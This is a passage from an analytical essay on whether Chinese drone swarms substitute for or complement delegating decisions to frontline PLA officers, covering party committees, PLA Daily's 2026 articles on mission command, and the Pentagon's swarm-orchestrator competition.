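The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* presents swarms as an appealing answer to the PLA's worry about the competence of its soldiers and commanders. It quotes Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, who sees a growing consensus in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could outperform people in specific tactical missions. According to the summary in a Hebrew version published by the Israeli newspaper Globes, swarms suit centralized control especially well, whereas Western armies encourage decisions in the field when needed.

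In *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, Kania (2021) expected the PLA to use AI differently from the US military because the two differ in strategic culture and organisation.

Two other versions are about headquarters more than platoons. Lim infers that the purges show distrust of human commanders and the turn to AI shows hope that machines will compensate for them. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view from thousands of PLA procurement requests. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes their view that China's leaders don't trust their own chain of command and want AI to anticipate an opponent's moves and make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. This kind of software advises generals. It could leave lieutenants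 with as much discretion as before, or less if generals use it to direct them more closely.

Chinese authors usually give other reasons for wanting swarms. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) surveys Chinese military and technical writing from 2020 to 2024 and finds four claimed advantages of uncrewed systems: fewer casualties, lower cost, easier operator training, and a better chance for a weaker force against a stronger one. Easier training comes closest to the foreign argument about junior officers, but an army with excellent lieutenants would want it too. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, gives three advantages of swarms over single drones: their numbers, their mix of types, and their ability to shift large amounts of information processing to algorithms. He does not mention unreliable officers in the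 passages that Ditter quotes.

The PLA's official newspaper insists that machines will not replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating that a human commander has the final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, all AI-related coverage grew from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from about 5 percent to 6. Lim warns that his counts of keywords and nearby phrases show how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way, not what officers believe.

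The newspaper's assurance that "the commander" makes the final decision is compatible with the foreign argument, since that can mean a brigade commander fifty kilometres away. Its reason, that only a person can bear responsibility for war, does not establish how much a platoon leader should decide. PLA writers say that commanders perform badly and that machines may do better at some tactical tasks. Foreign analysts conclude from these claims that swarms would let the PLA avoid trusting its junior officers. Some PLA writers drew the opposite lesson in 2026 and proposed giving frontline officers more say.

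China has good reasons to build swarms apart from any doubts about its junior officers. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the Journal that China is looking for ways to use small, smart drones in large numbers simply because it has them, according to the version in Globes. Chinese factories make more than 80 percent of the world's small drones. Cheung and other analysts say the PLA has learned from jamming in Ukraine the value of drones that can keep operating without a pilot. Ditter finds that the PLA is developing swarms for a landing on Taiwan or a blockade of the island. Doubts about junior officers may make swarms more attractive, but nobody has shown that those doubts drive the programme.

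Patents don't settle the question either. Globes reports at least 930 Chinese patent applications related to swarm intelligence since early 2022, against about 60 in the United States. Chinese organisations filed at least ten of the US applications. Chinese universities give patents more weight when they judge their scientists, which explains part of the gap.

### Swarm 1, Swarm 2 and Atlas

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company, has built China's best-known swarm launchers. According to a 2020 Chinese aeronautical university report cited by Ditter, CETC tested a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and also dropped drones from a helicopter. The drones flew in formation, changed formation, watched the ground and made precision strikes. In May 2021 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), reported a test of a launcher for up to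 200 drones. On air, Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, an air force professor, called it a very important step towards a "true swarm", which suggests he didn't think the PLA had one yet.

The truck system, Swarm 1, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, and Swarm 2 followed in 2024. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* says Swarm 2's drones have a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and can fly for more than an hour. They can carry munitions, radio relays, or cameras and other reconnaissance equipment. In footage from 2024, CCTV said that several Swarm 1 trucks together could launch up to 200 drones, which could split into groups for reconnaissance, strikes and deception.

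On 25 March 2026 CCTV showed a complete system it called Atlas, with a Swarm 2 launch truck, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Each launch truck can launch 48 drones, and the command vehicle reportedly controls 96, enough for two trucks. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, calls the broadcast the first demonstration of the system's whole process.

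CCTV also said, according to 3DTested, that "even a single person" could control more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles, and that an anti-jamming algorithm lets the drones continue without contact with the operator. BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* repeats the figure and credits the South China Morning Post, but adds no independent evidence. The claim rests on state media alone, as do the performance figures for Atlas.

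A force could probably launch 200 drones on one person's command. OFFSET's commanders attempted the much harder job of giving a swarm new tasks for hours, with help from a dozen or so colleagues. At Atlas's ratios of 48 drones to a truck and 96 to a command vehicle, 200 drones need five trucks, each with at least a driver, and three command vehicles. Either the lone operator uses a different arrangement or "control" means less than it did at Fort Campbell. CCTV also gave no workload or failure data of the kind OFFSET's teams published.

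By late 2026 there were few public signs that the PLA had swarms in regular service. In August China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed army troops training with robot dogs and drones, but it is unclear from the report whether the drones coordinated. In September CETC's research institute wrote that China was moving faster from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment. Liang's account of that article lists two swarm achievements for the year: the televised Atlas demonstration and a civilian swarm that watched a typhoon come ashore. CETC also complained of duplicated projects and too much hype, and asked for more realistic drills to make swarms ready for combat. As a manufacturer, CETC has an interest in asking for more work, but little reason to understate how widely the PLA already uses its swarms.

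### Hawks against doves

Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing, which has close links to the PLA, did the best-known Chinese experiment on swarm tactics. They wanted to simulate a fight between two groups of drones in real time. They based the defending drones on hawks, which pick out the most vulnerable bird in a flock, and the attacking drones on doves, which try to dodge. In a five-against-five simulation, the hawks destroyed all the doves in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent in April 2024.

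The Journal asked Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, to assess the work. He considered it a relatively minor advance, although the model represents how drones fly better than many other animal-inspired simulations do. He also thought it showed a practical interest in winning "a specific game", in which one side defends something and the other attacks it.

Five seconds is far too short for a person to choose five targets and send the orders. Before the fight, the engineers at Beihang gave every hawk the same preference for attacking the weakest aircraft first. They also decided what "weakest" meant. In a company of soldiers, the officer on the spot might decide which target to attack first.

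The simulation doesn't show how real drones would get the information the hawks used. Bradley says that drones still can't perceive one another well enough to know each other's positions, so they depend almost entirely on radio messages that an enemy can disrupt. Globes reports that Duan Haibin, the Beihang professor who led the research, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese researchers were trying to solve this by imitating the eyes of eagles and fruit flies. The hawks also never have to judge whether attacking a dove serves their purpose, because all the doves are enemies and there is no reason to leave one alone.

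Opponents can exploit a fixed preference. If hawks always attack the weakest aircraft, an enemy can send a cheap drone that flies badly ahead of the dangerous ones. Chinese officers are familiar with such tricks. The PLA's newspaper described how Azerbaijan, in its 2020 war with Armenia, sent converted An-2 transport planes into range as decoys. When the Armenians switched on their radars or opened fire, they revealed their positions.

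### One command post above, cooperation below

PLA writers have discussed since at least 2020 how a single command post could coordinate dozens of drones at once, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington. Early Chinese research concentrated on flying large formations. Chinese naval engineers cited by Ditter thought this focus had left China behind, because the Americans had already moved on to swarms for particular combat missions.

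CETC describes current technology as much less centralized inside the swarm, with networks that have no central node, drones that reassign tasks among themselves, and "collective emergence". This is compatible with central command, because a single command post can still task the whole group. In Scharre's terms, the PLA seems to want central planning for the mission and consensus or emergent coordination for its execution.

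Lim finds that articles about autonomy in the PLA's newspaper describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to step in. This is command by intervention, in which the commander sets a task, lets the drones proceed, and interrupts only to stop or redirect them. It falls between mission command and centralized command because the drones don't interpret the purpose of a task but can change their method without asking.

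The radio link is a problem for a party that wants control. CCTV advertises drones that keep working after they lose contact with the operator, when a commander can no longer intervene. In heavy jamming, the commander can rely only on the limits that engineers and planners set before launch.

A swarm with fully emergent coordination would make this worse, because a controlling party wants to avoid the unpredictability that Scharre conceded. Designers can reply that emergence need only govern spacing, routes and the order of attack, inside a fixed area and against fixed types of target. The party could accept not knowing which drone will hit which radar. But such limits cover only what somebody thought to write down, which did not include the hospital in the earlier example.

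### What a swarm could take over

CETC's own list of strengths and gaps, as Liang reports it, shows roughly how much of the Five Incapables a swarm might remedy.

| What some commanders cannot do | What CETC says swarms can do | What CETC lists as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the situation | Combine several drones' sensor data to find targets and see through camouflage | Spotting small targets against a cluttered background |
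| Understand superiors' intent | No claim | Not on the list |
| Make operational decisions | Plan routes, change formation, divide tasks | New tactics against an enemy who adapts |
| Deploy troops | Organize scouting, strikes and damage assessment within the swarm | Working with ground and naval robots and with other services |
| Deal with unexpected situations | Recover from losses, jamming and broken links | Learning entirely on their own during an operation |

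These are a manufacturer's claims, and some of them cover only part of the problem. A swarm that fills the gap left by a lost drone has dealt with an unexpected situation only in a narrow sense, since its designers expected losses. Dividing tasks among identical drones is also much simpler than deploying a platoon with two tired sections and one machine gun. The most important omission is understanding the battalion's intent, because a lieutenant who misunderstands it will use the drones for the wrong purpose, however well the system allocates them.

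### Discretion moves to engineers and planners

Using a swarm shifts some of the lieutenant's discretion to the engineers who write the rules and to the staff officers who choose the area, targets and limits for each mission. Neither group clearly knows more about war than the lieutenant does. A Beihang engineer has no more combat experience than a platoon leader, and the Two Inabilities apply to staff officers as well.

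Supporters of the substitution argument can answer that the party only needs to move discretion to where it can supervise it, not remove it. Engineers work in state companies and universities, in peacetime, with time for review. Superiors can order tests and demand changes, and one correction can go to every drone in the force. They can't review in advance how a lieutenant will respond to a surprise. This seems right, but an engineer's mistake also goes to every drone, whereas a hundred poorly trained lieutenants make different mistakes.

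Engineers can learn from other people's wars too. Ditter found that China has extensively studied drone use in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh. Engineers can also train software on thousands of simulated battles, more than any platoon could fight. But simulations need realistic data. Bradley says engineers struggle to find enough of it to train reliable models, and the PLA's own exercises may not supply it. If units take shortcuts in training and stage problems to please their superiors, software trained on their records will learn from unrealistic exercises. Fabricated data is one of the themes Lim looked for in the PLA's newspaper.

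An officer also has to decide to use the swarm, and Blasko reports that the PLA press criticizes commanders who "do not dare", are not willing or are not able to use the new kinds of forces assigned to them. An officer who fears blame may not launch the drones, or may lose the target while asking for permission. Easier controls would help officers who don't know how to use a swarm, but would do little for those who are afraid to. The PLA could move the decision up to a brigade headquarters, but then the swarm couldn't react to local events until a distant officer had noticed the opportunity and launched it.

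### Doubts among Chinese experts

Chinese military writing about AI is often very confident. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, calling AI-driven warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. RAND (2026) describes integrating AI into operations and strategy as one of Xi's top priorities, so officers who share that priority have reason to promise a lot.

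Chinese specialists have still published doubts about how far software can replace people. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that autonomous equipment was spreading fast but was not yet ready to replace most soldiers. Even Wu, who is enthusiastic about algorithms, expects uncrewed forces to fight alongside crewed ones. He also warns that an enemy could decipher the algorithms that control a swarm, and recommends several layers of encryption, frequent changes and different codes for different groups of drones. Separate codes would limit the damage from one break-in but would not help against an enemy who works out the swarm's rules by watching it fight.

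Opaque software also creates a problem for the PLA's position on command, because its newspaper insists that a human commander bears the responsibility. If a trained program attacks the wrong ship and nobody can explain why, the commander is responsible for a choice he or she neither made nor understood. The PLA could require simple rules that officers can inspect, much like the libraries of tactics at Fort Campbell, but a swarm following such rules would struggle with surprises, as the PLA complains its officers do.

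The substitution argument is most convincing for short missions with distinctive targets, such as an attack on radars and warships at the start of a landing on Taiwan. Planners could choose those targets in peacetime, and few lieutenants would have much say in the attack anyway. In 2020, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology called such landings the most complex of all joint operations and expected swarms to play a pivotal part in them. After the first wave, though, soldiers would have to come ashore and find out which defenders had survived. Their lieutenants, in their first battle, would have to decide what to do when boats landed on the wrong beach.

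## China's 2026 debate on letting frontline officers decide

PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, often discusses giving junior officers more authority. The PLA would have little reason to discuss this if swarms freed it from needing capable ones. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, the newspaper ran at least four articles on the subject between 30 July and late November 2026. They are opinion pieces, not orders, and would hardly be needed if the PLA already delegated freely. But the party controls the newspaper, so officers are evidently allowed to argue for delegation in print, even during a purge of their superiors.

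### What the articles propose

In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, the defence analyst Tang traces the discussion to February 2025, when PLA Daily took up "battlefield execution", the ability of frontline commanders to turn a superior's intent into results. A second article, on 4 June 2026, called for rules that define what each unit may decide on the spot. Higher headquarters would set the objective and some general requirements, and the unit would choose its tactics. On 30 July, PLA Daily used the Western term "mission command", calling it the "basic mode of distributed operations". It argued that dispersed units that receive no orders in real time have to decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent.

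Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin made a more detailed proposal on 18 October. A frontline unit's authority would widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again once conditions settled. They wrote that forces in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They also argued that long-range weapons can easily hit large, fixed command posts, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

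The difficulty is deciding what should "automatically" give a unit more authority. If the unit itself declares the threat, it can expand its authority whenever it likes, but if headquarters declares it, the unit must again ask for permission. A written trigger, such as incoming rocket fire or ten minutes without radio contact, would avoid both problems. But planners would then be determining in advance when an officer may decide, much as they do for a swarm. Narrowing the authority again may be even harder, because a unit that has lost contact might not learn that the emergency is over.

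On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote about Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that lets frontline units share targeting data. By their account, troops can strike a target without asking again if it is inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote, also citing Russia's jammers, which can cut a unit off from its commanders. Their article ran on the paper's foreign-military page, perhaps a safer place to recommend a practice than a page about the PLA's own faults. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) rates Beijing's study of the war as the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting in it.

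These proposals give officers different amounts of freedom. The Delta rule covers the decision to fire. In the earlier example of the battery beside the hospital, it would let a lieutenant strike the vehicles without asking permission, but it would not let him drop the strike and use the drones to keep the radar switched off. The June proposal might let him do that, because it leaves tactics to the unit.

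Shi and Zhao would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under centralized command, because they say flexibility has "boundaries". A campaign here is an operation on the scale of a landing on Taiwan. Western armies that practise mission command don't let lieutenants redesign campaigns either, so this limit doesn't make the proposal insincere.

### A commander, a commissar and a committee

PLA officers ask before acting partly because the party built their command system so that no officer decides important matters alone. Yuhan Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, describes how this works in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026). He is not the Jaehwan Lim who counted PLA Daily's articles on AI.

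Each unit at regiment level or above has a party committee, with a standing committee of five or six leading members. The political commissar, the officer responsible for the party's work in the unit, is usually the standing committee's secretary, and the military commander is usually its deputy secretary. The standing committee decides all "major issues", including military affairs. The commander carries out the military side of its decisions and the commissar carries out the political side. The two are equals, and either may be the more experienced officer. Battalions and companies also have political officers, with less senior titles.

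This can slow decisions. Members have to consult before acting, and if the commander and commissar disagree, the system has no clear way to settle the dispute. The two may also give subordinates different versions of what they want, which is a particular problem for mission command because it depends on one clear intent.

Suppose a company spots a rocket launcher that will drive off in ten minutes. The company asks its battalion for permission to strike, and the battalion asks the brigade. If each request takes three minutes and the brigade's commander and commissar need six minutes to agree, twelve minutes pass before the brigade can send its answer. Letting the company decide would avoid this delay, but no party committee would have considered the strike beforehand.

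An existing exception lets a commander decide alone in an emergency and report to the party committee afterwards. Yuhan Lim notes that the definition of an emergency may be too vague for a smooth switch from two decision-makers to one. A commander who uses the exception also has to justify it to a committee whose secretary comments on his performance to his superior. Shi and Zhao's proposal looks like an attempt to define an emergency more clearly and extend the exception to frontline units, although they may not present it that way.

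Yuhan Lim defends parts of the system, arguing that many military decisions are not urgent and that a second opinion can catch mistakes. Political officers are also often competent soldiers. During a clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced its captain and directed the fighting. Some scholars think commissars have in practice always ranked below commanders, though Yuhan Lim considers the evidence uncertain. He observes that a company commander seizing a hill needs less political input than a fleet commander sending a carrier group into an opponent's waters. This suggests that the party could delegate small tactical decisions without giving up much control.

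Others put more weight on the dangers. A paper by the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025) credits the system with cohesion and quick responses to soldiers' problems, but identifies unity of command as a weakness that opponents could exploit. In *Peace Disease*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) warn of disagreement, confusion, slower responses and less initiative in combat. They drew partly on interviews with American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese operators who had dealt with the PLA directly. None of those encounters took place in a major war, so the delays that critics expect in combat remain a prediction.

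### RAND's study of mission command

PLA Daily's authors were joining an existing argument. At RAND, an American research institute, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues studied Chinese military writings, and they summarize the study in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...* (2026). They find that the PLA expects new technology and large amounts of battlefield data to place more demands on human decision-makers, whereas the case for swarms as a replacement assumes that technology will relieve people of decisions. Some PLA researchers recommend mission command as the remedy, but Beijing's preference for political control works against it. The RAND researchers therefore expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete, and they describe three ways it might go.

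In one scenario, Beijing concludes that centralized command no longer works and trusts its officers with more authority. The PLA would then decide faster and cope better with the loss of its headquarters, which would make the American tactic of attacking an enemy's command system less effective. China's leaders might also become more willing to use force.

In another, senior leaders support mission command but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Units experiment inconsistently, and senior officers increasingly use "skip-echelon command", bypassing intermediate units to give orders directly to those below. Some units perform well, while others exceed their authority.

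The third possibility is that the party keeps centralized command and accepts slower, less flexible decisions. Defense News, reporting on the full study, adds that skip-echelon command might become more common in this case as well.

A general who bypasses a battalion to direct a platoon still depends on the lieutenant to understand the order. Swarms would suit this skip-echelon command very well because the general could task them directly, without a lieutenant at the front. The same drones could also serve a battalion allowed to use them as it sees fit. The technology is compatible with each of RAND's futures, so buying it does not commit the PLA to any one of them.

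Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that "ample evidence" shows Chinese strategists advocating mission command. He said that some units are trying it in some exercises, but that it's unclear how widely the PLA is adopting it. The study's examples are special operations forces and warships in distant waters. Both often work far from their superiors, and special forces select their people carefully, so they are an easier test of mission command than an ordinary infantry company under artillery fire for the first time.

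The RAND study and the 2026 articles agree, but they are similar evidence because both show what Chinese military authors recommend. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues warn that micromanagement could leave frontline units with autonomy "in name only", and more articles in favour of delegation cannot rule that out.

### Who would use the authority

Giving lieutenants more freedom helps less if their sergeants cannot use any of it. In a Small Wars Journal article on Chinese sergeants, a US Army sergeant major writes that the PLA had no professional sergeant corps like those in the West for much of its history. It relied on short-term conscripts, while officers handled training, discipline and tactical leadership. It has since encouraged longer service and technical education, and many sergeants now study engineering, information technology or weapons maintenance.

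Chinese sergeants' technical skills have grown faster than their authority to make tactical decisions. They help carry out plans that officers direct, and political officers do some of the work that Western armies give to sergeants, such as looking after morale and welfare. A Chinese lieutenant with five urgent problems therefore probably has fewer people used to settling one alone than a Western one would. The author cites as evidence Russia's early failures in Ukraine, where senior officers often slowed tactical decisions by intervening, but she cautions that Russia's experience does not predict China's.

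A sergeant corps like this is better prepared for swarms than for mission command. Launching, repairing and recharging drones is technical work, and OFFSET needed a lot of it. But someone still has to decide what the drones should do next, and these sergeants rarely practise making that kind of decision.

The purges give officers another reason to be careful. *China Wants to Replace Its Generals with Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of Jaehwan Lim's article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, mentions an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders. An officer filling a post temporarily has good reason to avoid a conspicuous mistake. Lim argues that fear of punishment may also lead officers to exaggerate their units' readiness. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certifications and proficiency reports among the PLA's existing problems. They cannot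 tell whether the PLA is replacing purged officers with competent people or merely loyal ones.

Tang offers some evidence against the idea that the purges of 2025 and 2026 simply discouraged talk of autonomy. Since the purges the PLA has tightened political control, and in 2025 Chinese military writers put more emphasis on getting approval from above before changing a plan. But in the June 2026 article, it was still up to frontline commanders to work out how to reach an objective. Tang sees the PLA as swinging between political control and combat effectiveness, with autonomy confined to defined areas in wartime.

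Written rules might help in a fearful army. A lieutenant who can point to a regulation that allowed him to strike is safer than one who relied on his general's intent, which the general can reinterpret afterwards. But the rule protects him only in situations its drafters foresaw, and mission command matters most in unforeseen ones. The protection also depends on superiors honouring the rule when a permitted decision turns out badly. None of this evidence measures how often junior officers act on their own, so the effect of the purges on lieutenants is only inferred from their incentives.

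### Substitutes or complements

The foreign argument for Chinese swarms treats machine autonomy as a substitute for delegating decisions to people, so that more of one makes the other less valuable. The 2026 articles suggest that the two might be complements, with each making the other more valuable.

Party control and the state of the sergeant corps both favour the reading that autonomous swarms are a substitute for letting frontline officers decide. Georgetown research on PLA procurement also supports it. The researchers found requests for swarms that can identify, track and attack targets together without outside help. According to The Decoder's summary of their view, China's leaders fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm them. Using swarms would also address PLA Daily's complaint about speed, since a swarm with approved targets can strike sooner than a lieutenant who must first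 check a screen.

Drone swarms are less help when headquarters are destroyed. If missiles destroy the brigade's command post, a swarm can finish its last task, but somebody else must give it the next one. A nearby officer who knows the brigade's intent and has permission to act on it could do so. The officer's authority is more valuable with a swarm, because he can use the drones to search a valley or attack a battery. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle with targets it has not planned for. Here too, drones can find the target while a person with authority decides whether it is worth attacking.

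A 2023 article in PLA Daily describes an arrangement of this kind, in which uncrewed vehicles fight as "partners" to crewed ones. People in the crewed vehicles issue tasks, and the uncrewed vehicles keep formation, avoid threats and carry out the tasks with some independence. This requires capable people near the fight. According to the article, uncrewed vehicles were not yet very autonomous, so the 2026 articles could have another explanation. The PLA might want to delegate to officers now because its machines are not ready, and take the authority back once they are.

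That explanation is hard to rule out. The people who write about delegation may also have little contact with those who buy swarms, in which case the articles and purchases don't reflect a single plan. Still, the articles are evidence against the stronger claim that the PLA already considers capable frontline officers unnecessary. Swarms seem more likely to complement these officers than replace them in ground fighting with damaged headquarters and unreliable links. Replacement is more plausible for strikes on targets that planners chose beforehand.

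### What exercises could show

Accounts of Chinese exercises usually come from state-controlled media and tend to teach a lesson. Xinmin Evening News (2025), a Shanghai newspaper, reported on a battalion that had recently converted to combined-arms infantry, which fights closely with other branches. In an exercise, the battalion broke through the "enemy" front line and, following its tradition of fierce pursuit, rushed on with its new equipment. It lost touch with the units beside it and drove into a trap set by enemy reinforcements. The battalion commander later admitted that he and his men had neglected coordination, which increased their losses.

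The battalion took plenty of initiative but used it badly. The brigade responded by training more often with the air force, army helicopters, special forces and electronic-warfare units. In a later exercise, one of its battalion-sized groups took its objective quickly with helicopter and artillery support, though participants complained that helicopter crews could have passed on intelligence faster. The story suggests that bolder officers need better links with other units, but it involves no swarm and doesn't compare these officers with ones who had to ask permission first.

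A better test would vary both. Suppose a brigade repeats an exercise against the same opponent, with the same jamming, and counts how many of 20 unplanned targets it hits in time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Officers must ask first | Officers may decide | Gain from delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swarm | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| With a swarm, if the two are complements | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| With a swarm, if the two are substitutes | 11 | 12 | 1 |

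Under both readings, the brigade does best with a swarm and delegation together, so a good result from that combination alone would not show which reading is right. The two readings differ on whether delegation helps more with the swarm than without it. The brigade would also have to count attacks on the wrong targets, because officers who fire at everything will hit more of the right ones too. It would need many runs, in varying order, because units learn from one attempt to the next.

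The PLA is unlikely to publish such figures, but outsiders could still learn something from who gives the swarm its next task after the umpires declare the headquarters destroyed. If the drones fly home or wait for a higher headquarters, the PLA is using them as an extension of central command. If a company commander takes them over and changes the plan, the PLA is relying on the officer as well. It would also help to know whether the umpires announced the loss of the headquarters in advance.

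Tang expects the PLA to hold a large exercise, a set of drills or a conference to show progress before its 2027 modernization deadline. Such an event could easily become one of the staged "problem shows" that the military press complains about. A flawless televised swarm attack would be little evidence of delegation. Superiors publicly backing a lieutenant who departed from the plan for a good reason and failed would be stronger evidence, because it would give other lieutenants some reason to believe they could do the same.

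## The United States, Britain and Israel: swarms in forces that delegate

American, British and Israeli officers already learn some form of the mission command that PLA Daily recommends. Their armed forces therefore have less need of swarms to compensate for officers who lack the authority to make decisions, but they still have to work out where a swarm fits in a command structure that delegates. They could treat it as a subordinate that receives the commander's intent and chooses the method, or as equipment for a lieutenant or sergeant, in which case only that person has to understand the intent.

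### Orders in plain English

In the Pentagon's largest effort of this kind, a commander would direct a swarm as if it were a subordinate. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, opened a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software through which one person would direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles. It should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" (DIU, 2026).

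In 2015, before the software existed, Scharre expected that people would command uncrewed vehicles at the level of the mission. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a system for three to six vehicles in which the operator asks for an outcome, such as getting a camera on a target, instead of telling a vehicle to drive ten metres north-east and turn. OFFSET's operators still had to pick each tactic from a library, a choice that an orchestrator would make for them.

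Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the competition opened, wanted people to "work the way they already command" by stating the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities. His list leaves out the purpose, which is the reason the commander wants an effect such as a radar going silent.

DIU's sample orders don't include a purpose either. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes two of them. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" specifies the method completely. The other tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for more orders unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo", which is a rule with one exception. Speaking either order would be much easier than programming it, but a lieutenant who received only orders like these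 would not be working under mission command.

### Taking an intent statement apart

Suppose the battalion in the earlier example, which wanted the air-defence battery gone, had explained itself more fully:

*Our helicopters must bring a company up the valley between 07:00 and 07:20 without losses, so that it can hold the pass by nightfall. Deal with the battery first and the machine guns second. Stay 300 metres from the hospital. Keep a third of the drones for the flight back. Do nothing that draws the enemy's reserve into the valley.*

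| Part of the statement | What software can store | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Between 07:00 and 07:20 | A start time and an end time | Whether to carry on if the helicopters are late |
| Battery first, machine guns second | A ranked list of target types | Where to rank a weapon that nobody listed |
| 300 metres from the hospital | A closed area on the map | The clinic that is not on the map |
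| A third for the flight back | A minimum reserve | When the first flight is in enough trouble to spend it |
| No losses, and the pass held by nightfall | The sentence itself, or a stand-in such as "battery radar off" | Whether something other than an attack would serve better |
| Do not draw in the reserve | Forbidden areas or weapons, once someone has guessed what would provoke the enemy | How the enemy will actually react |

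The first four parts translate well into goals, limits and priorities, and some of the technology for this is old. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from The Economist, says that Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago with a simple version. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target and the second attacks the next. Newer products go further. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury, a commercial orchestrator that enforces timing, priorities, the phases of a mission and "operational authorities", meaning who may order what. When one aircraft finds the target, Fury redirects other vehicles, and it reports the damage afterwards.

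The last two parts are harder. A current language model could read the whole statement and suggest an alternative to the attack, such as a later flight, but it may lack the facts to judge one. It cannot assess a later flight unless someone has connected it to the helicopter squadron's schedule, and it can judge the enemy's reserve only from the reports it receives. It also lacks permission to drop the attack. A lieutenant under mission command may do so if the attack no longer serves the purpose, and will expect the battalion commander's backing. Someone would have to grant an orchestrator the same freedom in advance and take responsibility for how the orchestrator used it.

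That takes trust, which in Kikuchi's account forms between people through long contact. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes why this is difficult for the operator. Search, a test pilot, has worked on the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters. He recalls that with one keystroke he went from being a pilot to being something like a dog handler. Pilots have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction, but the new software may do something that is both unexpected and correct. Search has reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for these aircraft, and he finds no guidance that teaches an operator to tell a clever surprise from a fault.

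Search wants a manual that rates a task by its difficulty for the software, which may differ from its difficulty for a person. The manual would express the risk as a probability, account for how much attention the operator can spare, and define how far the operator is responsible when conditions change. His evidence is one pilot's experience with single aircraft, and an operator with a swarm would also have difficulty telling which drone had behaved unexpectedly. But his point applies to intent generally. An operator who stops the drones whenever they depart from the expected method has returned to centralized command, regardless of what the order said.

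The claim that a swarm can take commander's intent as a subordinate would is about half right. A swarm can be given a required result and limits and choose much of the method, which is more freedom than many lieutenants get. It is much less clear whether it can recognize that the result no longer matters. A fairly cheap exercise could test this. The commander would give an orchestrator the full statement above, then cancel the helicopter flight and mention this only in a routine message to another unit that the orchestrator also receives. A good lieutenant who heard the message would call off the attack, or at least ask whether to go ahead.

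### What the competition measures

Companies had to apply for the Orchestrator competition by 25 January and be ready for a first round of tests within ten days of selection. Harder rounds would follow over six months, and companies that failed a round dropped out. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public only when the competition ends.

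According to Executive Gov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and works with many kinds of vehicle. Both are sensible measures after OFFSET, but an entry could do well on both and still carry out an order that serves no purpose.

DIU's guidance also requires the orchestrator to keep working when the communications link is intermittent, and it may eventually have to run without any connection to remote computers. It must also show operators accurately what they can still control, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who sees twelve drones on a screen will naturally assume that all twelve can receive commands, even though the last message from four of them may be several minutes old.

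### One operator and three strikes

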